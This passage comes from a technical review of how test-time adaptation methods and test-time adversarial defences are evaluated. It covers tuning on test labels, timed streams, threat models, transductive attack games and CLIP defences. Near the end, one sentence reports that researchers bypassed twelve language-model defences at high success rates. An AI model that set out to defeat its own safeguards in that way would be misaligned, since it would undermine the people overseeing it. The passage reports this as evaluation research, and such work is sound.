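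Unequal access can also make a result more convincing when the method with less access wins, because a win with more access may only show that the access was useful. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent used less data but had a lower error than two domain adaptation methods that trained jointly on labelled source images and the test images, which had errors of 16.7% and 18.3%. The order reversed on a harder shift, from handwritten digits to house numbers, where Tent's error was 79.8% and two methods with joint access reached 38.7% and 45.5%.

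One recent method uses two kinds of extra access: a pool of unlabelled test-domain images and a separate vision model called DINOv2. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present it in *Test-Time Prototype Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, for systems that assign each pixel of an image to one of several categories named in words. The method first uses DINOv2 to collect typical features for each category from the pool. It raised one base system's score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 38.2 to 41.9. A rival that works on each image alone reached 40.6. The 1.3-point lead over the rival could come from the pool or from DINOv2. On two base systems that already used an outside vision model, the method's gain fell from 3.7 points to about 2, which suggests that DINOv2 explains part of the gain.

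### The TTAB benchmark

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, built TTAB, a benchmark that runs eleven adaptation methods in one code library. In their original papers, the methods had between one and six settings to tune, only some reset the model, and several changed the original training. Many of those papers tested a narrow range of shifts that suited their own method.

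The first is that adaptation is extremely sensitive to its settings. They ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, varying the number of steps per batch and the learning rate, which scales each gradient step. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Learning rate | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
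| 0.001 | 69.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| 0.005 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| 0.01 | 66.7% | 62.3% | 38.5% | 38.7% | 30.5% |
| 0.05 | 26.7% | 17.5% | 16.9% | 14.5% | 19.4% |

The same method ranges from 73.7% to 14.5% accuracy on one corruption. Worryingly, neighbouring settings can give very different results. At a learning rate of 0.005, a single step is nearly as good as any setting in the table, but five steps lower accuracy by 40 points. SHOT, a 2020 method that makes individual predictions confident while keeping the predicted classes varied, ranges from 74.1% to 9.7%.

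Choosing which version of an adapted model to keep was hard even with true labels. Zhao and colleagues let SHOT take many steps on each batch and kept the version that scored best on that batch's labels. Accuracy rose for the first few batches and then dropped quickly, because the best model for one batch was a poor starting point for the next. They therefore scored the methods under two optimistic procedures. One resets the model after every batch and uses labels to decide when to stop. The other carries the updates forward and also searches for the best learning rate and number of steps. The scores estimate what a method could achieve with ideal tuning, so they are higher than a user would get.

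The second finding is that the base model matters as much as the adaptation method. Zhao and colleagues saved a network at many points during training and adapted each version. Versions that were more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate afterwards. But when they trained the network with AugMix or PixMix, both strong augmentations, adaptation added little because training had already removed much of the error that adaptation would otherwise have removed. They describe this as good training practice having adverse effects on adaptation, but the fully trained AugMix and PixMix networks still had the best accuracy after adaptation. A paper that reports only the gain from adaptation can make its method look better by starting from a weaker model.

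The third finding is that no method handles every kind of shift, even with ideal tuning. The table gives error rates for some methods. In the last two columns, the classes arrive unevenly, so a batch may contain mostly one class. The fourth column uses clean photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | New photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | Waterbirds, worst group | Clean CIFAR-10, uneven classes | CIFAR-10-C, uneven classes |
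|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.3% | 12.8% | 29.1% | 7.8% | 44.3% |
| New normalisation statistics | 27.5% | 19.0% | 38.1% | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Tent, online | 21.7% | 17.9% | 24.2% | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| SHOT, online | 21.0% | 14.8% | 27.0% | 39.1% | 51.2% |
| Test-time training, online | 20.0% | 13.5% | 24.0% | 9.0% | 29.7% |
| MEMO, episodic | 38.1% | 10.8% | 34.3% | 0.1% | 12.7% |

The first column shows the test that most adaptation papers use, and every method in the table improves results there. Most of the methods make results worse on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs without added corruption. Tent and SHOT improve results for the worst group on Waterbirds, but Zhao and colleagues warn that these gains depend on unrealistic tuning. On ColoredMNIST, where a digit's colour predicts its label in training but is misleading in testing, the best method still had an error rate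 of 67.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

MEMO's last two figures look too good. MEMO is meant to adapt to one image and then reset, so the order of the images should not affect it. Yet on the same corruptions its error was 38.1% in shuffled order and 12.7% with uneven classes. The use of labels seems a likelier cause than MEMO's focus on individual images, which Zhao and colleagues credit. If a batch contains almost only ships, labels can be used to pick the moment when adaptation has pushed the model towards predicting "ship" every time, and this collapse then produces a low error.

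### Tuning without test labels

Researchers in domain generalisation had faced the tuning problem earlier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes three ways to choose settings: hold back some data from every training domain, hold out one training domain at a time, or use labelled data from the test domain. It limits the last option to 20 queries per method. The choice matters a great deal. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) notes that most of the reported gains on ColoredMNIST vanished once researchers stopped using the test environment to choose the model.

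Test labels can also leak in less visible ways, for instance when a researcher narrows the range of settings after seeing earlier test results. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests testing each trained model on several domains, because one group of settings is unlikely to suit all of them. With three test domains instead of one, the benefit of tuning on test labels shrank by 35% to 79%.

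For test-time adaptation, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured what happens when the tester has no test labels. They ran seven methods on five datasets and chose the settings by five substitutes for test accuracy:

- accuracy on labelled source images after adaptation;
- accuracy on a different shifted dataset;
- the entropy of the model's predictions;
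- agreement between predictions for altered copies of an image;
- how tightly the features of similar images cluster.

For comparison, they also chose settings using 100 labelled test images and using all the test labels. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C for four methods and some of these ways of choosing settings. AdaContrast is a 2022 method that updates all the weights and trains the model to treat altered copies of an image alike. Without adaptation, the base model scored 18.0%.

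| Method | Source accuracy | Another dataset | Entropy | 100 test labels | All test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 28.0% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| EATA | 28.9% | 14.6% | 2.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| MEMO | 24.2% | 23.9% | 22.6% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
| AdaContrast | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% |

EATA beats Tent by almost five points when settings are chosen using all the test labels, but trails it by 16 points and does worse than no adaptation when settings are carried over from another dataset. Over the five datasets, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth when all the labels were available, but Tent ranked above EATA under four of the five substitute ways of choosing settings. MEMO moved from fourth place to first or second, largely because it resets after every image and so cannot drift far whatever its settings.

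Entropy is a very poor criterion for choosing the settings of methods that minimise entropy, because it favours the settings that make the model collapse. Cygert and colleagues got better results when the selection rule measured something the method did not optimise, such as agreement between copies for Tent. Such rules usually came within a few points of the best settings, though none worked everywhere.

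Tuning on all the labels also favours methods tested with more combinations of settings. Cygert and colleagues tried 8 combinations for most methods and 16 for EATA and SAR, a 2023 method that discards images with large or noisy gradients. If accuracy varied randomly between combinations with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 8 would typically be about 2.8 points above the mean and the best of 16 about 3.5. A method tested with 16 combinations would therefore appear about 0.7 points better than an equally good method tested with 8.

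Using 100 labelled images to choose settings helped more consistently than using any unsupervised rule. The chosen settings were usually within one point of the best, although for EATA on ImageNet-C they were almost four points below it. Many real users could label 100 images, but a comparison that allows this should give the same labels to the training-time defence, which could use them to choose between models or to retrain its last layer.

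Settings that do well on a short benchmark may also fail in longer use. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C test data ten times, Tent ended at 28.7% accuracy with settings from another dataset, compared with 60.4% with the best settings. After a single pass, the two had differed by less than a percentage point.

### A stream that does not wait

Ordinary benchmarks release the next batch only after the method has finished with the last one, so a method's speed does not affect its score. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a stream that runs at constant speed. By default, a new batch arrives in the time that the base model needs for one pass. A method that takes $k$ times as long can adapt to only one batch in $k$, and the most recently adapted model classifies the rest without further updates.

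A simplified example shows the cost. Suppose a method is 60% accurate on the batches it adapts to, but is ready for only one batch in three. An unadapted model with 40% accuracy handles the other two. The average is

$$\frac{60+40+40}{3}\approx 46.7\%,$$

so a fast method that scores 50% on every batch wins. The slow method would need 70% on its own batches to draw level. Alfarra and colleagues' rule is kinder to methods that carry updates forward, because skipped batches still benefit from earlier adaptation. If the last adapted model scored 57% on them, the average would be 58%.

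New normalisation statistics cost almost nothing and kept pace with the stream. Tent could use one batch in three, MEMO one in 54, and DDA, which cleans each image with a diffusion model, one in 810. These are the error rates on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, where the unadapted ResNet-50 has an error of 82.0%:

| Method | Stream waits | Constant-speed stream |
|---|---|---|
| New normalisation statistics | 66.7% | 66.7% |
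| SHOT (2020) | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Tent (2020) | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| EATA (2022) | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SAR (2023) | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| MEMO (2021) | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| DDA (2022) | 64.4% | 82.0% |

SAR beats SHOT by almost four points when the data stream pauses for adaptation to finish, but trails it by more than four when the stream keeps running. SHOT even improves slightly when it adapts to fewer batches. EATA stays ahead because it needs only the forward pass to decide which images to skip, while SAR must compute gradients before it can reject any. MEMO and DDA are so slow that the unadapted model makes nearly all the predictions.

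The ranking depends on the speed of the stream and on the architecture. When batches arrived at an eighth of the default rate or slower, SHOT was the worst of five methods and SAR the second best. At half the default rate, SHOT was second best. On a vision transformer, the time limit reduced SAR's accuracy more than Tent's, but SAR still had the lower error, at 54.5% against 61.1%. The finding that SHOT (2020) outperforms SAR (2023) is therefore limited to fast streams and one network.

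### Tempora

Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, accept the idea of a timed test but object to how Alfarra and colleagues carried it out. In the main version of the test, a second model answers whatever the first one misses, with no penalty, although a small device may not have room for both. The stream's speed depends on the base model's speed, whereas a real camera has a fixed frame rate. Rounding also makes the penalty for slowness rise in arbitrary steps. If batches arrive every 100 milliseconds, methods that take 101 and 199 milliseconds both miss every second batch. A method that finishes just after a batch arrives must also wait for the next one.

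Tempora measures time in milliseconds and lets a method pick up the latest waiting batch as soon as it is free. It has three scores for three kinds of deployment. The first is for streams with hard deadlines, where a missed batch gets no answer and counts as wrong:

$$\text{score}=\text{share of batches answered}\times\text{accuracy on those batches}.$$

Under this rule, the slow method in the example above would score 20%. Sreeram and colleagues ran nine methods on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, on a graphics card that needs about 39 milliseconds per batch, with a new batch arriving every 40 milliseconds. ETA is EATA without its protection against forgetting. CMF is a 2024 method that was the most accurate on 10 of the 15 corruptions when time did not count.

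| Method | Batches answered | Accuracy on those | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New normalisation statistics | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| ETA | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

Better tuning cannot make the lowest-scoring methods competitive. SAR outputs predictions for only 20.6% of batches, so it could not score above 20.6% even if every prediction were correct.

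The second score is for interactive use, where late answers lose value gradually. With $\lambda$ for the normal response time, $d$ for the extra delay and $T$ for the total response time at which an answer is worth half, each answer has the weight

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+d/(T-\lambda)}.$$

Tent adds about 57 milliseconds to the normal 40. If $T$ is 50 milliseconds, its answers keep only 15% of their value, which reduces its accuracy of 42.9% to an effective accuracy of 6.5%. If $T$ is one second, the same delay reduces the value by about 6%.

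The third score limits a method to a fixed total of extra computing time, as a battery might, and the model is frozen when that time runs out. With one second for each corruption, five of the six gradient-based methods were frozen after a few dozen batches at most and scored 0.1% on everything afterwards. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to normalisation statistics that had not yet settled. The freezing rule is as much at fault as the methods, because a developer could return to the base model when the time runs out and score 18%.

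Across 16 time limits and 15 corruptions, CMF lost 211 of 240 comparisons. ETA won 103, more than any other method, though it won none without a time limit. When batches arrived at a quarter of the maximum rate, the ranking was almost the same as in an untimed test (rank correlation 0.97), but at the maximum rate the correlation was −0.19. An untimed ranking is therefore a good guide for a lightly loaded system but not for a busy one. The winners also changed on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer without a powerful graphics card, so the exact ranking does not transfer between devices.

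Timed tests mostly compare adaptation methods with one another. A test that compares them with a training-time defence should allow the static model as much computing time as the adaptation method. Tent takes 2.4 times as long per batch as the network it adapts, and a developer could use that time to run a larger static network instead.

### Shuffled streams and unknown classes

Wang and colleagues shuffled the test images and gave every method the same order. The shared order makes the comparison fair, but shuffling also gives each batch the balanced mix of classes needed to estimate normalisation statistics well. TTAB's results on clean photographs with uneven classes show how much performance depends on this balance.

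Methods designed for uneven streams can do badly in other conditions. LAME, from *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, adjusts a network's predictions without changing the network. It suits streams in which neighbouring images tend to share a class. It did worse than no adaptation in all 240 of Tempora's shuffled tests, but that is little evidence of how it performs on the streams it was designed for. RoTTA, a 2023 method, keeps a class-balanced memory of recent images. On an uneven CIFAR-10-C stream, it cut the error from 43.5% to 26.5% when the stream was paused while it adapted. Alfarra and colleagues found that its error rose to 49.0% when images arrived at a constant speed, because a slow method collects fewer images for its memory. Each of these tests relaxes one convenient assumption, and a method that does well when one is relaxed can fail when two are relaxed together.

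Most benchmarks also use only test images from classes the model was trained on. A wildlife camera will eventually photograph an animal that was not in the training set, and the system should then give no answer. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, mixed corrupted CIFAR-10 images with an equal number of corrupted house-number images, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They measured accuracy on the known classes and the chance that the model assigns higher confidence to a random image from a known class than to a random house number. Random confidence scores would give 50% on the second measure.

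| Method | Accuracy on known classes | Known image ranked above unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% |
| UniEnt with Tent | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Tent with a separate probability for each class | 85.1% | 83.0% |

Tent improves accuracy but makes unknown images harder to detect, because it trains the model to be more confident on every image, including the unknown images of house numbers. SoTTA learns only from images on which the model is already confident, and it has the best accuracy and the worst detection. UniEnt lowers entropy on images it treats as known and raises it on the others. The last row is Li and Shelhamer's own baseline, which gives each class a separate probability. All ten probabilities can therefore be low at once, whereas an ordinary classifier's must sum to 1.

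The accuracies in the table also assume that the system never declines a known image. With a confidence threshold chosen to balance classifying known images correctly against rejecting unknown ones, Tent correctly classifies 70.2% of known images and rejects 59.8% of unknown ones, compared with 65.2% and 89.5% for UniEnt. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, so accuracy on known classes is not enough to choose between them. Most such tests fix the share of unknown images at half of every batch. Li and Shelhamer varied that share and found that it strongly affected the existing methods.

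### Training data that resemble the test shift

A defence can gain an advantage if its training resembles the test. In 2020, Tent outperformed a noise-trained network overall on ImageNet-C, with lower error on every type of corruption except noise. Three of the benchmark's 15 corruptions are noise, so the noise-trained network's average error partly reflects training on corruptions like those in the test. AugMix avoided this advantage by excluding from training every alteration that resembled a test corruption.

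The same overlap can occur at test time. Cygert and colleagues point out that MEMO, AdaContrast and RMT, another method in their comparison, alter the test images during adaptation, and that some of these alterations were also used to create ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C. This may give the three methods an advantage on those two datasets. The results on natural shifts, such as ImageNet-V2, don't have this problem. AdaContrast and MEMO raised accuracy there from 58.7% to about 62% or 63%, while Tent, EATA and SAR gained almost nothing even with the best settings, so overlap cannot fully explain the success of AdaContrast and MEMO.

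Pretraining is harder to control. Most experiments in domain generalisation start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, then test it on a supposedly unseen domain, but some of those domains consist of ordinary photographs much like ImageNet's. To look for signs of this overlap, Yu and colleagues compared retraining the whole network on the new training domains with freezing the pretrained features and retraining only the last layer. If success depended mainly on the new training data, retraining the whole network should work better.

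On OfficeHome, which contains household objects in four visual styles, the frozen features scored 67.9% and full retraining scored 65.5%. On PACS, the frozen features scored about the same as full retraining when the test domain was photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) but much lower when it was sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). In general, the more a test domain resembled ImageNet, the better the frozen features did. Yu and colleagues conclude that pretraining had leaked information about the test domain.

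The evidence is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it. Retraining a large network on a few thousand images can damage good features, which would also give frozen networks an advantage, and features learned from photographs should work best on photographs even without leakage. Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels, and with this pretraining, full retraining again performed better on OfficeHome. However, the accuracy of a fully retrained ResNet-50 fell from 65.5% to 57.3% with the label-free method they adopted for their new leaderboard. Removing the overlap this way means testing weaker models than developers would use.

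Web-scale pretraining makes defences harder to compare. Yu and colleagues could measure how far each test domain lay from ImageNet because ImageNet is public. Outsiders can rarely do this for collections of billions of images, which probably include sketches, fog, snow and badly compressed photographs. Robustness gained from such data is as good as any other for deployment, but it confounds comparisons between defences. Giving every defence the same pretrained weights removes the largest part of this confounding, but a method that only preserves those weights better can still appear to have learned to generalise.

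## Comparing defences that assume different attackers

A defence's score under attack depends on what the attacker may know and do, as well as on the data and computing time the defence uses. One CIFAR-10 network with the test-time defence dent scored 80.1% under one attack, 61.7% under a second and 58.4% under a third, all with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker may change, know and query.

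### What an attacker may know and do

Two attackers with the same pixel budget can still differ in at least seven ways.

| What varies | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Sees only its answers | Knows its weights |
| Knowledge of the defence | Does not know that one exists | Knows the whole procedure |
| Queries | None, or a fixed number | Unlimited |
| Control of inputs | One image | Every image in a batch |
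| Order of inputs | Has no say in it | Chooses it |
| View of the defender's state | Sees only the original model | Sees every updated model and stored input |
| Random draws | Can only simulate them | Knows them in advance |

The last four rows do not affect a static, deterministic model, which gives an image the same prediction whatever else is in the batch. Threat models written for static models therefore omit these rows. A tester who reuses such a threat model for a test-time defence can easily make assumptions that favour the defender on all four without noticing.

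Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a test should give the attacker plenty of computing power, because the aim is to learn whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could defeat it in a day.

### A game in which the defender moves last

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, wrote down the rules for attacking a transductive defence, which learns from the batch it must classify. One round goes as follows:

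1. The defender trains a base model on labelled data.
2. The attacker receives a clean test batch with its labels. Knowing the base model, the training data and the defender's update rule, the attacker perturbs each image within the limit.
3. The defender receives the perturbed images without labels and produces a new model from them.
4. A referee measures the new model's accuracy on the perturbed images.

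Any random draws in step 3 come after the attacker's move, so they stay private. A game with several rounds also needs rules on whether the attacker sees the defender's updated models between rounds, and whether the attacker may collect images and choose the order in which to send them.

The fixed-function argument does not cover this game, because the defender can use other test inputs and private randomness. Moving last therefore has some value here, and it makes the attacker's problem harder to solve. Write $B'$ for the perturbed batch and $\theta^*$ for the parameters that the defender learns from it. The attacker wants

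$$\max_{B'}\ L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*,B')\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{defence}}(\theta,B').$$

The attacker faces a two-level optimisation problem, with the defender's training nested inside the attacker's search for a batch. Each change to the batch also changes the model being attacked, so the attacker has to run the defender's training to find out which model a candidate batch produces. Computing a gradient through all of that training is rarely practical.

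A one-dimensional example shows how an attack that ignores the inner problem can fail. Half the inputs in a batch are cats with a score of 1, and half are dogs with a score of $-1$. The base model labels positive scores "cat". An attacker who can move each score by up to 1.2 wants the cats labelled as dogs. Against the base model, moving every cat to $-0.2$ is enough. But if the defence resets the threshold to the mean of the batch, moving only the cats lowers the threshold to $-0.6$, and the cats are still labelled correctly. If the attacker also moves the dogs up to 0.2, the mean returns to zero and every label is wrong. This second attack stays within the same limit of 1.2, but someone testing only the base model would have no reason to look for it.

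Perturbations often transfer between similar models. Chen and colleagues' stronger test uses this to search for a batch that defeats a range of models the defence might produce, so the attacker does not have to predict exactly which one it will be.

### What happened to the published defences

The table gives results for four defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The weaker test is AutoAttack, run against the complete defence for dent and against a separate static model for the other three. The last column gives the lowest score that Chen and colleagues obtained with their other attacks.

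| Defence | Static model for comparison | Weaker test | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dent, on an adversarially trained network | 57.3% | 80.1% | 58.4% |
| RMC, on an adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| Domain-adversarial training on the test batch | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining with fresh randomness | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

Dent adjusts the scales and shifts in a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. Its apparent gain of 23 points shrank to about one. Attackers could break it without solving the two-level problem, by using perturbations computed on the base model, provided that these caused confident mistakes. AutoAttack's perturbations, which often lie only just past the decision boundary, left dent at 61.7% when transferred in the same way. Across seven adversarially trained base models, dent's lowest score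 ranged from 0.6 points below the base model's to 2.4 points above it.

Those figures are for images that reach dent in a random order. When the attacker could pool up to 256 images and group them by class, all seven defended networks scored 2.5 to 7.7 points below their base models. Dent works on batches of 128, so each batch then held only about half of the ten classes. The likely cause is a term in dent's objective that rewards varied labels in every batch, which pushes the model towards wrong answers when a batch contains few classes.

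RMC (runtime masking and cleansing) is a 2020 defence that retrains the network for every test image and keeps the changes for later images. It retrains on the 1,024 training examples, some clean and some attacked, whose features are closest to the image's. Its developers had tested it only with attacks that ignored the defence. Under the stronger test, RMC was less accurate than its own base model, averaging 38.5% over five runs (standard deviation 2.1 points) compared with 43.6% (1.3 points). A plausible reason is that an attacked image has neighbours from the wrong class, so RMC trains the network on misleading examples. RMC did raise accuracy on clean images, from 83.2% to 90.9%.

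On an ordinary base model, RMC was 97.6% accurate under one weak attack but only 93.1% accurate on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so no defence can truly be more accurate under attack than on clean images, and a score like this points to a fault in the attack.

Domain-adversarial training, a method from domain adaptation, trains a new network on the labelled data and the unlabelled test batch together, and pushes the network to use features that look the same in both. Chen and colleagues tested it as a defence. An attack that repeatedly adjusted the batch to defeat the defence's latest model left 54.0% accuracy, while an attack that searched for perturbations that defeat many models left 5.5%. An evaluation can therefore use an attack that takes full account of the defence and still overestimate robustness by almost 50 points.

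In all these tests, the attacker could not see the defender's updated models, which again favours the defence. The last column is therefore an upper bound, even for an attacker of the kind tested.

### Retraining with fresh randomness

In one defence that kept a clear gain, the defender adversarially trains a new network from a new random start after each batch arrives. The attacker knows the training procedure but not the random draws. Chen and colleagues trained ten such networks, computed perturbations that worked against all ten, and tried them on a newly trained one. The new network's accuracy was 54.12%, compared with 45.29% for a static network with the same kind of training. On handwritten digits, the figures were 94.27% and 86.61%.

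Chen and colleagues call the result "somewhat surprising", but it was partly foreseeable from earlier transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues' network had also resisted perturbations computed on a separately trained copy much better than it resisted a white-box attack. When a defence trains a fresh network, every attacker has to work from copies. Using ten copies instead of one probably makes the attack stronger, but nobody has shown how far a hundred would lower the score.

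The gain comes from private randomness, not from information about the shift contained in the batch. A defender could get the same protection by training secret networks in advance and using each for only one batch. Either way, every batch requires a full run of adversarial training, which is too much computation for most deployed systems.

### A guarantee for learners that may abstain

Private randomness helps a defence only while the attacker doesn't know the random choices. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that holds even against an attacker who can predict everything the defender will do. The guarantee also holds when the attacker replaces test inputs with anything at all, but the learner must be allowed to decline to answer.

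A classifier must be able to abstain and to see the test inputs first if it is to withstand an attacker who repeats a single mistake. If it must always answer, the attacker can find one mistake and submit it repeatedly, as in Goodfellow's example of the repeated photograph. If it can abstain but must decide where before seeing the test inputs, it cannot know which mistake the attacker will repeat. Seeing the whole batch first allows it to detect a suspicious cluster of similar inputs.

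The learner, called Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier $h$. The attacker, who knows $h$ and the rest of the procedure, then modifies any number of test inputs. Next, Rejectron searches for a second classifier that agrees with $h$ on all the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a small share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs.

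The proof that few errors remain assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the class of classifiers being searched. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the training data, because $h$ makes no mistakes there. If $h$ were still wrong on more than $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, the true rule would be a suitable rival and the search would continue.

With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for

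$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac1\delta.$$

Rejectron gives a wrong answer on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs and would reject at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the original, unmodified inputs. The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, $d$ is 2, so 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples give an $\varepsilon$ of about 7.6%.

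The formula gives no useful guarantee for deep networks. With 50,000 training images and as many test images, $\varepsilon$ is below 100% only if $d$ is less than about 1,500, but a class of networks that can fit any labelling of its 50,000 training images has, by definition, a VC dimension $d$ of at least 50,000. A better proof would not help much, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for some classes, any learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

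Chen and colleagues tested a variant, URejectron, with an 18-layer network on photographs of German traffic signs. They used the basic form that Goldwasser and colleagues had used in their own experiments, which trains a second network to tell training images from test images and rejects those that clearly belong to the test set. It worked against perturbations from projected gradient descent but failed in two other cases:

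- Another standard attack produced perturbations so slight that the second network did not notice them, and the classifier mislabelled the images.
- When the ordinary images were slightly brighter than the training images, the system rejected all of them, although the classifier was 98.9% accurate on them.

In the first case, the system made the errors that the guarantee is meant to rule out. The second case is compatible with the theory, which limits rejections only for inputs from the training distribution $P$. For a shifted distribution $Q$, the rejection rate may be higher by up to the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is usually close to its maximum for images. Such a learner can therefore be safe against an attacker but reject too many inputs to be useful at a new hospital.

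Later theoretical work returns to small perturbations and no longer covers arbitrary inputs. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) describes a learner that never abstains and looks for a classifier that gives a single label to everything within the perturbation limit of each test input. The unperturbed image lies within that limit, so it must get the same label, although the learner never sees it. The guarantee requires that some classifier in the class be robust to perturbations twice as large as the attacker's limit. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learner that can abstain needs the class to contain a classifier robust to perturbations only two thirds as large as the attacker's limit, though the learner may not find a suitable classifier.

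Palumbo and colleagues also built a practical version, which scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and compared it with the best earlier result, 66.6%. The two figures measure different things, because a system that may abstain gets credit for rejecting a perturbed image, whereas a static model has to label it correctly. The best static model on RobustBench now scores 75.3% without abstaining.

### The dispute over CLIP

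Several defences from 2025 and 2026 depend on the simpler assumption that the attacker does not know about them. They protect CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images to match pictures with text. To classify photographs, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the phrase that fits best. CLIP's weights are public, and many larger systems use it unchanged. Without a defence, perturbations of 4/255 reduce its accuracy almost to zero.

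Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) introduced test-time counterattack (TTC), the first test-time defence for CLIP, in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. They noticed that CLIP's internal features for an attacked image move unusually little under weak random noise. When TTC detects this, it searches for a change to the image that moves the features as far as possible from where the attacker put them.

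The newest method in this line is ReACT-CLIP (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, August 2026). It uses an image's response to noise to estimate how strongly to correct the image's features, and makes no correction if the image seems clean. Malik, Aremu and colleagues computed every perturbation on undefended CLIP before applying the defence. They list TTC and four other defences that follow the same protocol. Averaged over 12 datasets, ReACT-CLIP was 65.4% accurate on clean images and about 60% accurate under attack at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255.

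Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Beyond False Stability* that attacking the public model is a realistic test, because an attacker can download CLIP but cannot see what a company has added to it. This fairly describes an attacker who prepares images once and sends them to many services. There is also some evidence that real attackers are unsophisticated. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2019 study of people evading filters for explicit images, who mostly used a fixed set of conspicuous tricks, such as covering part of the picture with a coloured rectangle. But those people were not using small gradient-based perturbations, so the study is better evidence that attackers are generally unsophisticated than that this test is realistic.

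But secrecy is a weak basis for the claim. Developers publish these defences, often with code, so a company that adopts one depends on nobody guessing which. Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker knows the design of a system, and Nasr and colleagues argue for the same assumption in machine learning. The papers on CLIP acknowledge the problem. Xing and colleagues note that specially designed attacks had defeated earlier test-time defences, and *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which extends TTC, calls existing defences "susceptible to attacks designed to circumvent their mechanisms".

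The attack on undefended CLIP is also fragile. In experiments by Malik, Naseer and Khan, it reduced a large version of CLIP to 0.01% accuracy, but adding strong random noise to every image brought accuracy back to 60.5%. If plain noise can undo most of an attack, surviving that attack is weak evidence that a more elaborate defence works.

ReACT-CLIP's scores suggest that its test missed successful perturbations. Its accuracy rose from 58.5% at a perturbation budget of 1/255 to 61.0% at 4/255, but true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of detecting weak attacks. That reasonably explains the defence's behaviour, but it also means that an attacker with the larger budget would do better to use less of it. Malik and colleagues report similar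 scores under AutoAttack, but they computed those perturbations on undefended CLIP too, so using AutoAttack did not make the test more demanding.

The difference in attackers distorts comparisons with training-time defences most. The same experiments include three adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which scored between 0.9% and 5.6% at 4/255. Scores that low almost certainly mean that the attacks targeted these models directly, because Mądry and colleagues' transfer tests showed that perturbations from an ordinary network barely affect an adversarially trained one. One of the fine-tuned models, FARE, is 54.4% accurate on clean images and might score nearly that much against the attacker that ReACT-CLIP faced, which would reduce ReACT-CLIP's lead over it from 60 points to about 7.

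Language-model defences were overestimated in much the same way. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 of them, most with an attack success rate above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

### ATAC under both assumptions

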